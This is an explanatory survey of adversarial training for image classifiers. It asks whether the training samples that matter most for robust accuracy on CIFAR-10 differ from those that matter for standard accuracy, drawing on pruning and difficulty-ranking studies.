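# Do the training samples that matter for adversarial robustness differ from those that matter for standard accuracy?

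## Adversarial training and the scoring of training samples

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool it. For instance, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make the classifier pick the wrong class. A common illustration, used in *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), is a stop sign that a car's vision system mistakes for a speed-limit sign. Standard training, which uses unmodified inputs, gives very little protection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a network trained to 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack.

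Adversarial training fixes part of this, but it typically runs more than ten times slower than standard training. Discarding half the training set without losing robustness would therefore save a lot of computing. Researchers know fairly well which samples can be safely discarded in standard training, but it isn't obvious that the same ones can be discarded in adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works

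Standard training looks for model weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small over inputs $x$ with labels $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The adversary picks the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, and training adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite that change. Usually $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change whose size, in some norm, is at most a perturbation budget ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε; in the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and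 an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value shift by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255.

One training step has two halves. First comes the attack. Take a batch of images, move each one to a random point within its budget, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (not the weights). Nudge every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, pull the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

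$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

where $\Pi$ does the pulling back. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. The second half is an ordinary weight update, except that it uses the perturbed images with their original labels. The next time the same photograph comes up, the weights have changed and the attack starts again from scratch, so the network rarely sees the same version twice. (A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies updating on the worst-case input, but real networks don't satisfy its assumptions. The practical argument is that the adversarial loss does go down.)

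The resulting model is evaluated on two measures. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. With standard training, the wide version of their architecture reached 95.2% standard accuracy.

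Some of that loss may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% standard accuracy, but a small shift to each of them reverses the average, and robust accuracy drops below 1%. They proved that any classifier for this problem with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much training data it uses. The result shows that standard and robust accuracy can depend on different features of the input, but it leaves open whether they depend on different training samples.

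### TRADES, AutoAttack and robust overfitting

The main alternative to training on PGD examples alone is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: inputs the model gets wrong outright, and inputs it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an attack can push them across. The training loss has a term for each:

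$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction and $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of $x$. In plain adversarial training, the attack moves the prediction away from the label, while in TRADES it moves the prediction away from the model's prediction on the clean image. The label appears only in the first term of the TRADES loss, the clean loss, so a wrong label harms training through that term and doesn't enter the robustness penalty directly.

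The weight $1/\lambda$ in TRADES controls the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The usual setting is 6, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still includes TRADES at that setting.

A weak attack misses adversarial examples and so overstates a model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two faults in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and results depend heavily on the size chosen. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic when a model is very confident, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

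AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class, and Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

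Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published (non-randomized) models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one. The drop was often modest, such as from 47.0% to 44.0% for a model from Mądry and colleagues and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES. For 13 models it exceeded ten points, and one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. This matters when comparing training subsets because, if dropping some samples raises PGD accuracy by two points, the model may be more robust, or its gradients may simply have become less useful to PGD.

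A second trap is measuring at the wrong point in training. Under standard training, test performance tends to improve, or at least not suffer, however long training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust test error reached its low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust error on the training set kept falling. This pattern is called robust overfitting. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

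Stopping at the best checkpoint avoids most of the damage from overfitting. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, matching the 43.4% reported for TRADES. So a subset of the data can look better at the final checkpoint just because training on it overfits less, whatever causes the overfitting. Researchers comparing subsets therefore need to report which checkpoint they use.

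### Difficulty, uncertainty and importance

Research on training samples tends to conflate three properties. Difficulty is how poorly the model fits a sample during training, usually given as a rank within the dataset. Dynamic uncertainty is how much the model's confidence in the sample's correct label fluctuates between epochs (full passes through the data). Importance is how much test performance changes if you remove the sample, or a group of samples, and retrain.

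Difficulty and uncertainty are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but the most difficult samples have little uncertainty. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), a study of language datasets, measured each sample's difficulty by the mean probability of the correct label across epochs, and its uncertainty by how much that probability varied. A sample that the model gets wrong in every epoch has a low mean and hardly any variation, while an uncertain sample is one on which the model keeps changing its decision. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that the samples the model always gets wrong are frequently mislabelled.

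Only importance is a claim about what happens when a sample goes away. Difficulty and uncertainty are proxies for it, popular because they come almost free with a training run, while measuring importance directly means retraining again and again. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made the direct measurement affordable by estimation. Their memorization score is the difference

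$$\Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid x_i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid x_i \text{ left out}]$$

and their influence score is the same difference measured on a test image instead of on $x_i$ itself. Networks turned out to memorize outliers and wrong labels, as one would expect. They also memorized samples that markedly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. A sample that a network can only learn by rote may still be well worth having.

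Even perfect leave-one-out scores don't add up to the value of a group of samples, and in practice people remove samples in groups. For example, two near-identical photographs each score close to zero because either can substitute for the other, yet removing both might hurt the model's performance.

### Two scores from standard training

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a sample that it had classified correctly the last time the sample came up. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images had no forgetting events in five separate runs. They ranked samples that the network never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often, so a high rank can mean that a sample is consistently difficult as well as that the network is uncertain about it.

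They then tested the ranking by removing images from the training set. When they removed the least-forgotten images first, they could drop 30% of CIFAR-10 with about the same test accuracy, and 35% with a loss of under 0.2 points. Removing images at random lowered accuracy much sooner. They also removed blocks of 5,000 images from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy fell more when the block contained more-forgotten images, until the very end of the ranking, where the trend reversed and some of the most-forgotten images seemed to be doing harm. Mislabelling is one likely reason, since after they scrambled 20% of the labels, the images with scrambled labels became the most forgotten.

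The other score is EL2N, the error-vector norm, from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. Write the model's predicted probabilities as a vector $p$ and the label as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The score is the length of the difference, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - y\rVert_2$, averaged over about ten networks a few epochs into training. Suppose there are three classes and the label is the first, so $y = (1, 0, 0)$. For a single network:

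| Predicted probabilities | Error vector | EL2N |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 |
| (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | (−0.60, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.79 |
| (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) | (−0.98, 0.95, 0.03) | 1.37 |

The maximum score is √2, about 1.41. The first sample is easy and the second is close to a decision boundary. The third could be a very unusual member of class one or a normal member of class two with the wrong label, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

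The reasoning behind EL2N is that it approximates the size of a sample's gradient, which limits how much dropping that sample can change the loss on any other sample in one training step. It is an upper limit only. A low score guarantees a small effect at that step, but a high score doesn't guarantee a large one, because gradients can cancel. (Paul and colleagues first reported that gradient sizes worked even before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug; the rest of the work replicated.)

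Training on only the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did not reduce test accuracy, and on the harder CIFAR-100, removing a quarter of the data reduced it by at most a point. Paul and colleagues also trained on a sliding window of 40% of CIFAR-10, moving from low scores to high. Accuracy rose as the window moved up, but the best window excluded roughly the 500 highest-scoring images. With 10% of the labels randomized, the best window excluded more high-scoring images.

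Work on standard training led to the view that hard samples are the most valuable, except for the very hardest, which are often mislabelled or atypical. The removal experiments support this view well on small image benchmarks. It is less clear how closely the scores track the importance of individual samples. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorization and either EL2N or forgetting on CIFAR-100, while Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found rank correlations above 0.7 between memorization and EL2N on ImageNet.

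Sorscher and colleagues also found that the rule depends on how much data there is. They analysed a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, learning from labels that another perceptron had produced. A briefly trained probe model ranks the samples by their distance from its decision boundary, and a new model trains on those kept after pruning. When samples are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, keeping the hard ones (those near the boundary) comfortably beats random selection. When samples are scarce, keeping the hard ones is worse than random, and it is better to keep the easy ones. Their intuition is that easy samples convey the rough shape of the boundary, which a model needs to learn before the detail in hard samples is much use. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with samples ranked by EL2N, showed the same switch. They suspect that earlier studies missed it because those studies began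 with large datasets.

The same analysis covers a probe whose boundary points in a slightly wrong direction. If the boundary is off by 10 degrees, pruning to less than 24% of the data brings no further gain, however much data there is. At 20 degrees, that threshold rises to 46%. A standard network's ranking, used to choose data for adversarial training, could easily be wrong in this way because the robust boundary differs from the standard one.

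Another reason to doubt that the rule transfers is that robustness may require more data. Xiong and colleagues, surveying 77 papers, concluded that a model needs more training samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. Fifty thousand images might therefore be plentiful for standard accuracy but scarce for robustness, in which case it would be better to keep the easy samples for robustness. This extrapolates from a model that doesn't include an adversary, but at least one experiment is consistent with it. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) split CIFAR-10 into a harder and an easier half. The harder half gave better standard accuracy than the easier half under standard training, but much worse robustness under adversarial training.

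Suppose we can train on only $k$ samples from a given dataset. For any subset $S$ of that size, let $A_{\text{std}}(S)$ be the standard accuracy after standard training on $S$, and let $A_{\text{rob}}(S)$ be the robust accuracy, under a stated attack and ε, after adversarial training on $S$. The question is then how much a subset that maximizes $A_{\text{std}}$ overlaps with one that maximizes $A_{\text{rob}}$, and how much robustness a model loses by training on the first instead of the second. Nobody can search all the subsets, so experiments compare rankings of samples, or groups cut from a ranking. These comparisons can mislead, because the two kinds of training could agree completely on which samples are hard, yet one could do best with the hardest samples and the other with the easiest.

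## Scoring the same samples under both kinds of training

The comparison that takes the least compute is to run both kinds of training on the full dataset, score every sample in each run, and compare the scores. The scores might rise or spread out overall, or individual samples might change rank. Only changes in rank affect which samples one would discard based on the ranking. For example, if adversarial training doubled every score, the 10,000 hardest images would stay the same.

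### Four scores

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measure difficulty by loss. They average a sample's loss over the $M$ epochs of a training run:

$$\bar{L}(x, A) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(w_i, A(x, w_i), y\big)$$

Here $w_i$ stands for the weights at epoch $i$, and $A$ is whatever the training procedure does to the image first. In standard training $A$ leaves the image alone, and in adversarial training it runs PGD against the current weights. The difficulty of a sample is then its percentile, with ties counting half:

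$$d(x, A) = P\big(\bar{L}(x,A) > \bar{L}(\tilde{x},A)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(\bar{L}(x,A) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x},A)\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a random sample from the same dataset. A sample with $d = 0.9$ is harder than about 90% of the dataset. (The example images in the paper carry values that run the other way, with the easiest aeroplane at 0.9994.) Using percentiles removes the scale of the loss. That helps here because an attack raises losses in general, so raw averages from the two kinds of training wouldn't be comparable.

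Dong and colleagues count correct answers instead. Their learning stability is the share of the $T$ epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{\,t : f_t(x + \delta_t) = y\,\}\big|$$

Samples with lower stability are more difficult. The raw stability values depend on how long training lasts, because a network trained for enough epochs eventually fits every sample, so only their ranking is used. One run of 160 epochs can produce at most 161 different values for 50,000 images. Averaging ranks over ten runs raised the number of different values to about 1,600, which is still coarse but enough to divide the dataset into a few large groups.

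Learning stability is one minus the average error rate over epochs. Liu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 by average error rate and by average loss, and the two rankings correlated at about 0.95, so the choice between these scores matters very little. Dong and colleagues also tried three other measures: the probability of the correct label on the clean image, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the first epoch in which the network gets the perturbed image right. All three correlated with learning stability but varied more across training setups. The images with the lowest stability looked ambiguous, and after inspecting them by hand, Dong and colleagues concluded that wrong labels did not fully explain the low stability.

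The average input gradient norm, or AIGN, comes from Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over $N$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \nabla_x L(w_i, x, y)\big\rVert_2$$

PGD follows the same gradient. To a first approximation, a change of ℓ2 length ε can raise the loss by ε times the length of this gradient, so when AIGN is high, a small change can raise the loss a lot. AIGN is also closely related to EL2N, because with cross-entropy loss the chain rule splits the pixel gradient into the error vector $p - y$ and a factor for how sensitive the network's outputs are to the pixels. A sample that the network keeps getting wrong therefore tends to have a high AIGN.

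Ramesh and colleagues tested whether images with higher AIGN are more vulnerable to attack, using a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. They attacked the training images in order of AIGN with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one. Robust accuracy fell roughly linearly as AIGN rose. So the images that are hard in standard training are also the ones a weak attack can most easily make the network misclassify, which is some reason to expect the standard and adversarial rankings to be related.

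Dynamic uncertainty measures something else. He and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for standard training, and Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, adapted it to adversarial training. Let $p_k$ be the network's confidence in the correct label at epoch $k$. Take the standard deviation of this confidence over a window of the last $J = 10$ epochs, where $\mu_k$ is the mean over the window:

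$$P_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(p_{k-j} - \mu_k\big)^2}$$

Then slide the window through all $K$ epochs and average:

$$U = \frac{1}{K-J}\sum_{k=J}^{K} P_k$$

The model's confidence on each of these three invented samples alternates between two values from epoch to epoch. The model classifies the wavering sample correctly whenever its confidence is 0.80. The difficulty percentile is calculated as if the three samples were the whole dataset.

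| Sample | Confidence in correct label | Share of epochs correct | Average loss | Difficulty percentile | Dynamic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.97, 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Wavering | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always wrong | 0.02, 0.04 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

For the wavering sample, every window of ten epochs holds five values of 0.20 and five of 0.80. The mean is 0.50 and each value is 0.30 away from it, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.09 / 9} \approx 0.32$. For the other two samples, each value is 0.01 from its mean, so the standard deviation is about 0.01. The easiest and hardest samples therefore have the same uncertainty, and a rule that discards the least uncertain samples would discard both.

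The short window also makes the score insensitive to slow learning. Suppose the confidence in a sample climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 300 epochs. Its standard deviation over the whole run is about 0.29, which is roughly its uncertainty under the *Dataset Cartography* measure. But within any ten epochs the confidence rises by only 0.03, so its dynamic uncertainty is about 0.01, the same as for the sample that is always right. Nieth and colleagues compare the score to a high-pass filter, which lets fast changes through and blocks slow ones. In standard training, the score's correlation was 0.97 with the strength of fast fluctuations in a sample's confidence and 0.86 with the strength of slow ones. Under ℓ2 adversarial training, the correlation with slow fluctuations was even lower.

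The score has three versions. $U$ comes from a network with standard training, $U_{adv}$ from an adversarially trained network given clean images, and $\tilde{U}_{adv}$ from the same network given perturbed images.

### How the scores shift under attack

In standard training, Nieth and colleagues found most dynamic-uncertainty scores close to zero, with a long tail of uncertain images. The adversarial scores had a relatively shorter tail. The difference comes from the confidence curves of individual images. In standard training, the curves rise smoothly to nearly 1 and stay there, except for images with high scores. In adversarial training, wide oscillation is normal, so a score that would be unusually high in standard training may be ordinary. One likely reason for the oscillation is that the network rarely sees the same perturbed version of an image twice.

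The clearest evidence on how attack size matters comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attack budgets (ε) of 0, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, where 0 is standard training. They then computed the average EL2N of the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest images, judged by how often the network misclassified them during training. The average stayed low and nearly constant across budgets for the easiest images, but rose substantially with ε for the hardest.

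They also looked at the clean and perturbed versions of each image in the network trained at a budget of 8. The two versions had similar EL2N for easy images, while for hard images the perturbed version had a much larger error. This difference between versions grew only after the cut in the learning rate. Before the cut, the network was doing badly on the hard images even without an attack. So the network does eventually learn many of the hard photographs as they are, but it learns their attacked versions less well. (Lee and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear classifier, that an attack widens the gap between hard and easy samples.)

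On CIFAR-100, Ramesh and colleagues found that adversarial training also shifts AIGN, leaving fewer images with low scores and spreading the rest over a wider range. They plot normalized scores, so this is probably a change in the shape of the distribution more than in the raw size of the gradients. The shift is compatible with the flat EL2N of the easiest images, because those are only a fifth of CIFAR-10 and the scores of the images in the middle can still change.

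The network's internal features change in a similar direction. Ramesh and colleagues projected the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network onto two dimensions. After standard training, the 10,000 images with the lowest AIGN formed compact clusters, one per class, while the 10,000 with the highest were at the edges and mixed with other classes. After adversarial training, even the low-AIGN images were harder to separate. Capturing 95% of the variation in that layer took 12 dimensions after standard training and 143 after adversarial training.

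These shifts could all occur without changing how the images rank by difficulty. If anything, we would expect hard images to get harder and easy ones to stay the same if the ranking were the same under both kinds of training.

### How far the rankings differ

Liu and colleagues directly compared the difficulty rankings of images under clean and adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using clean images, PGD examples, or examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack related to PGD. For each pair of rankings, they took the difference between each image's two difficulty percentiles and averaged it over all images.

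| Rankings compared | Average difference in percentile |
|---|---|
| Two standard runs | 0.019 |
| PGD on ResNet-18 and PGD on WideResNet-34 | 0.030 |
| Standard and FGSM | 0.061 |
| FGSM and PGD | 0.168 |
| Standard and PGD | 0.171 |
| Two unrelated rankings | 0.333 |

The last row is the calculated chance level: two independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. Liu and colleagues put it at 0.375, which looks like a mistake but makes little difference to the conclusion. The standard and PGD rankings are about halfway between identical and unrelated. On CIFAR-10, an image's position differs between the two rankings by about 8,600 places out of 50,000 on average.

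FGSM training orders the samples much more like standard training than like PGD training. It doesn't produce truly robust networks, so this fits the idea that the reordering accompanies robustness rather than resulting from perturbed training images alone.

The 0.171 exceeds the ordinary variation between runs, so the reordering is real, but its size relative to that variation is uncertain. In the comparison of attacks, two PGD runs differ by 0.086. In a separate comparison of architectures and training lengths, two PGD runs of what appears to be the same setup differ by only 0.016 to 0.019, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Switching from standard to PGD training moves images twice as far as rerunning PGD training does if the first figure is right, and nine to eleven times as far if the second is.

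Liu and colleagues also used networks trained on clean images to rank test images after common corruptions. On average, brightening the images shifted their ranks by 0.128 from the clean ranking, and JPEG compression shifted them by 0.184. Changing the contrast shifted them by 0.322, which is almost a complete reshuffle. PGD training therefore reorders the dataset about as much as JPEG compression does.

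Some of this reordering may happen between classes rather than within them. The hardest and easiest groups that Lee and colleagues selected were spread very unevenly over the ten classes, and they point out that adversarial training improves robustness more for some classes than for others. If cat images as a group became harder relative to truck images, they would all move up the ranking without changing order among themselves.

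The PGD ranking also uses both a different network and different images from the standard ranking, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two changes. Scoring clean images on an adversarially trained network would separate them. Nieth and colleagues compute such a score, $U_{adv}$, but don't report how much its ranking overlaps with the others.

Rankings from different kinds of adversarial training agree with each other much better. Dong and colleagues found that learning stability ranked images consistently across random seeds, numbers of epochs and three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a Wide ResNet). The ranking was also consistent across three training methods: PGD, TRADES, and MART, a relative of TRADES that puts extra weight on images whose correct label gets a low probability from the network. These comparisons were all between adversarial runs, so they don't directly test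 standard training, but they make it unlikely that the gap between the standard and PGD rankings is specific to one network.

This matters for anyone who wants to compute a ranking once and reuse it. Ramesh and colleagues compared AIGN on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, treated the ranking as a stable property of the dataset, and used it to choose data for both kinds of training. But agreement between architectures doesn't show that the ranking stays the same across kinds of training. In the distances above, changing the architecture under PGD moves images by 0.030, while changing from standard to PGD training moves them more than five times as far.

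Nieth and colleagues made the most direct comparison of which samples each ranking would discard. They pruned half of CIFAR-10 twice, once by $U$ and once by $\tilde{U}_{adv}$, and reported "only 37% overlap between the two sets". According to the caption of the accompanying figure, however, the two rankings lead to the same pruning decision for two thirds of all images. Checking whether both figures can be true takes some arithmetic.

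Let $a$ be the share of all images that both scores prune. Each score prunes half, so the share that neither prunes is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + a = a$, and the scores make the same decision on $2a$ of the images. For two random halves $a$ is 25%, and the decisions agree on 50% of images. The 37% could mean several things:

| Reading of the 37% | Pruned by both, as share of all images | Same decision |
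|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 37% | 74% |
| Share of each pruned half | 18.5% | 37% |
| Share of the images that at least one score prunes | 27% | 54% |
| Share of images on which the scores disagree | 31.5% | 63% |
| *The caption's two thirds* | *33%* | *67%* |
| *Two random halves* | *25%* | *50%* |

The caption's figure of two thirds is the safer one to use, and it puts agreement clearly above chance but far from complete. The 37% in the sentence is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define the overlap. The most natural reading is the share of each pruned half, but then agreement would be below chance, and images with low uncertainty in standard training would tend to have high uncertainty in adversarial training. The caption rules this out. The only reading close to the caption is that the scores disagree on 37% of images, which would make the word "overlap" a mistake,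 but this is a guess.

This can be compared with the distances from Liu and colleagues. Suppose an image is at percentile $u$ in one ranking and $v$ in the other. The two rankings lead to different pruning decisions for that image exactly when the cut-off falls between $u$ and $v$, which has probability $|u - v|$ if the cut-off is chosen at random. The average distance therefore equals the rate of disagreement averaged over all cut-offs. A distance of 0.171 means that the standard and PGD difficulty rankings agree on 83% of decisions on average, compared with 67% by chance.

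Disagreement is usually highest when the cut-off is in the middle. If the two rankings behave like two correlated normal variables, a distance of 0.171 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72, and to agreement on about 75% of decisions when pruning half the data. Agreement on two thirds of those decisions corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. So the difficulty rankings from standard and adversarial training seem to agree somewhat better than the uncertainty rankings do, although the conversion is rough and the two papers use different networks and training methods.

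Uncertainty might do worse simply because most scores under standard training are close to zero, so many images have almost the same score as the median cut-off. Small random differences between runs would be enough to move many of them across it. Nieth and colleagues don't report how well two standard runs, or two adversarial runs, agree. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the disagreement on one image in three comes from the attack.

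Another result in the same paper makes the overlap even harder to interpret. Nieth and colleagues built a score from all the frequencies in a sample's confidence curve, slow as well as fast. Under ℓ2 adversarial training, pruning with this score removed largely different images from pruning with dynamic uncertainty, yet the resulting models performed about equally well. If two scores from the same kind of training can lead to such different pruning with little effect on the model, a low overlap between standard and adversarial scores isn't good evidence that the two kinds of training need different data.

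A more practical test is to use a difficulty ranking from standard training in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues did this with a method that softens the labels of difficult samples, using difficulty scores from several sources. One was the consistency score from standard training, which is how often networks are expected to classify a sample correctly when they trained without it. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack was 51.8% without the method, 52.9% with the standard scores, and 54.0% with error counts from the adversarial run. With TRADES, it was 54.1%, 54.7% and 55.2%. The standard scores gave about half the gain that the error counts did. They also did slightly better than the adversarial run's cross-entropy loss, which gave 52.7% with PGD and 54.5% with TRADES, so the choice of score mattered about as much as the kind of training it came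 from.

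## Experiments that train on easy samples, on hard samples, or without the hardest

Comparing scores can show that two rankings of samples differ, but researchers have to change the training set, retrain and test the model to find out whether the difference matters. Dong et al., Liu et al. and Lee et al. have done this for adversarial training. In some experiments they trained on only easy or only hard samples, and in others they left out the hardest.

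### Training on only easy or only hard samples

Lee and colleagues trained separate WideResNet-28-10 networks, which are much larger than a ResNet-18, on the 10,000 easiest and the 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 110 epochs, using either standard training or PGD training at one of three perturbation budgets. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a strong attack that serves the same purpose as AutoAttack.

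| Training | Standard accuracy, easy | Standard accuracy, hard | Robust accuracy, easy | Robust accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.46 | 77.60 | – | – |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 75.66 | 45.47 | 62.00 | 22.54 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 69.65 | 32.17 | 51.51 | 9.04 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 61.63 | 19.92 | 39.56 | 8.68 |

The choice of group makes little difference under standard training but a large difference under PGD training, where a quarter of the usual perturbation budget is enough to produce a 30-point gap in standard accuracy. At the usual budget of 8/255, training on hard images gives a robust accuracy of 8.68%. A network that gave the same answer for every image would score 10%, because no attack can change a constant answer. The network still learns something from the hard images, since its standard accuracy is about twice the chance level.

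The gap in robust accuracy is wider at 4/255 (42 points) than at 8/255 (31 points), probably because of a floor effect. At 4/255, the network trained on hard images is already at about chance and can't fall much further, while the one trained on easy images still can.

One worry about this experiment is that both groups contain an uneven mix of classes. Birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs tend to be hard, while aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships and trucks tend to be easy. A network trained on few ships will classify ships poorly, however hard or easy the ships are.

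But class imbalance can't be the main explanation, because Liu and colleagues saw the same failure with balanced classes. They took the 1,000 easiest, 1,000 random or 1,000 hardest images from each class of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on each set of 10,000. With PGD training, the network trained on the hardest images did barely better than chance on the test set. The network trained on random images showed the usual robust overfitting, while the one trained on the easiest images showed none. When they trained on clean images or one-step FGSM examples instead, even the hardest images produced a usable network, and the gap between easy and hard was much smaller.

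Liu and colleagues also checked whether the network had failed to train properly on the hardest images. They extended training to 600 epochs, tried two lower learning rates, and switched the optimizer from stochastic gradient descent to Adam. Test performance stayed close to chance every time.

They then varied the budget, using 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Larger budgets worsened the late rise in test error for both the random and the hardest images. The main results also held on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with 20,000 images in each group and an ℓ∞ budget of about 5/255.

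Liu and colleagues ranked the images separately for standard and adversarial training, so the "hardest" images in the clean experiment are those that were hardest for a network trained on clean images. The standard and PGD rankings differ, so the two experiments use partly different images, which complicates comparing them. Lee and colleagues also chose hard images separately for each network when they plotted training curves, and may have done the same in the experiment described here.

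The experiment by Dong and colleagues avoids this problem. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by learning stability in PGD training, split each class in half by rank, and used the same two halves for standard and adversarial training. The harder half gave the better standard model, while the easier half gave the much more robust adversarially trained model. Because both kinds of training used the same class-balanced halves, the reversal must come from the training and what the model is tested on. This makes the experiment the cleanest evidence that the two goals favour different samples, although it covers only one dataset and one architecture (a variant of ResNet-18).

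In standard training, easy images gave slightly better results than hard ones when Lee and colleagues kept 10,000 images, but the hard half gave better results when Dong and colleagues kept 25,000. This fits the finding by Sorscher and colleagues that hard samples are more useful only when data is plentiful. Ten thousand images may be close to the point where hard samples become better than easy ones, and 25,000 may be well past it. In adversarial training, easy images gave much better results at both sizes, so if there is a similar switching point, it must be above 25,000 images.

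### Removing the hardest samples from the full dataset

Removing the hardest images from the full dataset is more realistic than training on hard images alone, because nobody would normally do the latter and a sample that is useless by itself might still help alongside many easy ones.

Dong and colleagues removed a growing share of the training images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, either at random or starting with the least stably learned. Each time, they trained a new network from scratch and tested its best checkpoint with AutoAttack.

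Removing images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. In PGD training, removing the hardest images first lowered it by less than one point, even with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet removed. In standard training, by contrast, Toneva and colleagues could safely remove the easiest images.

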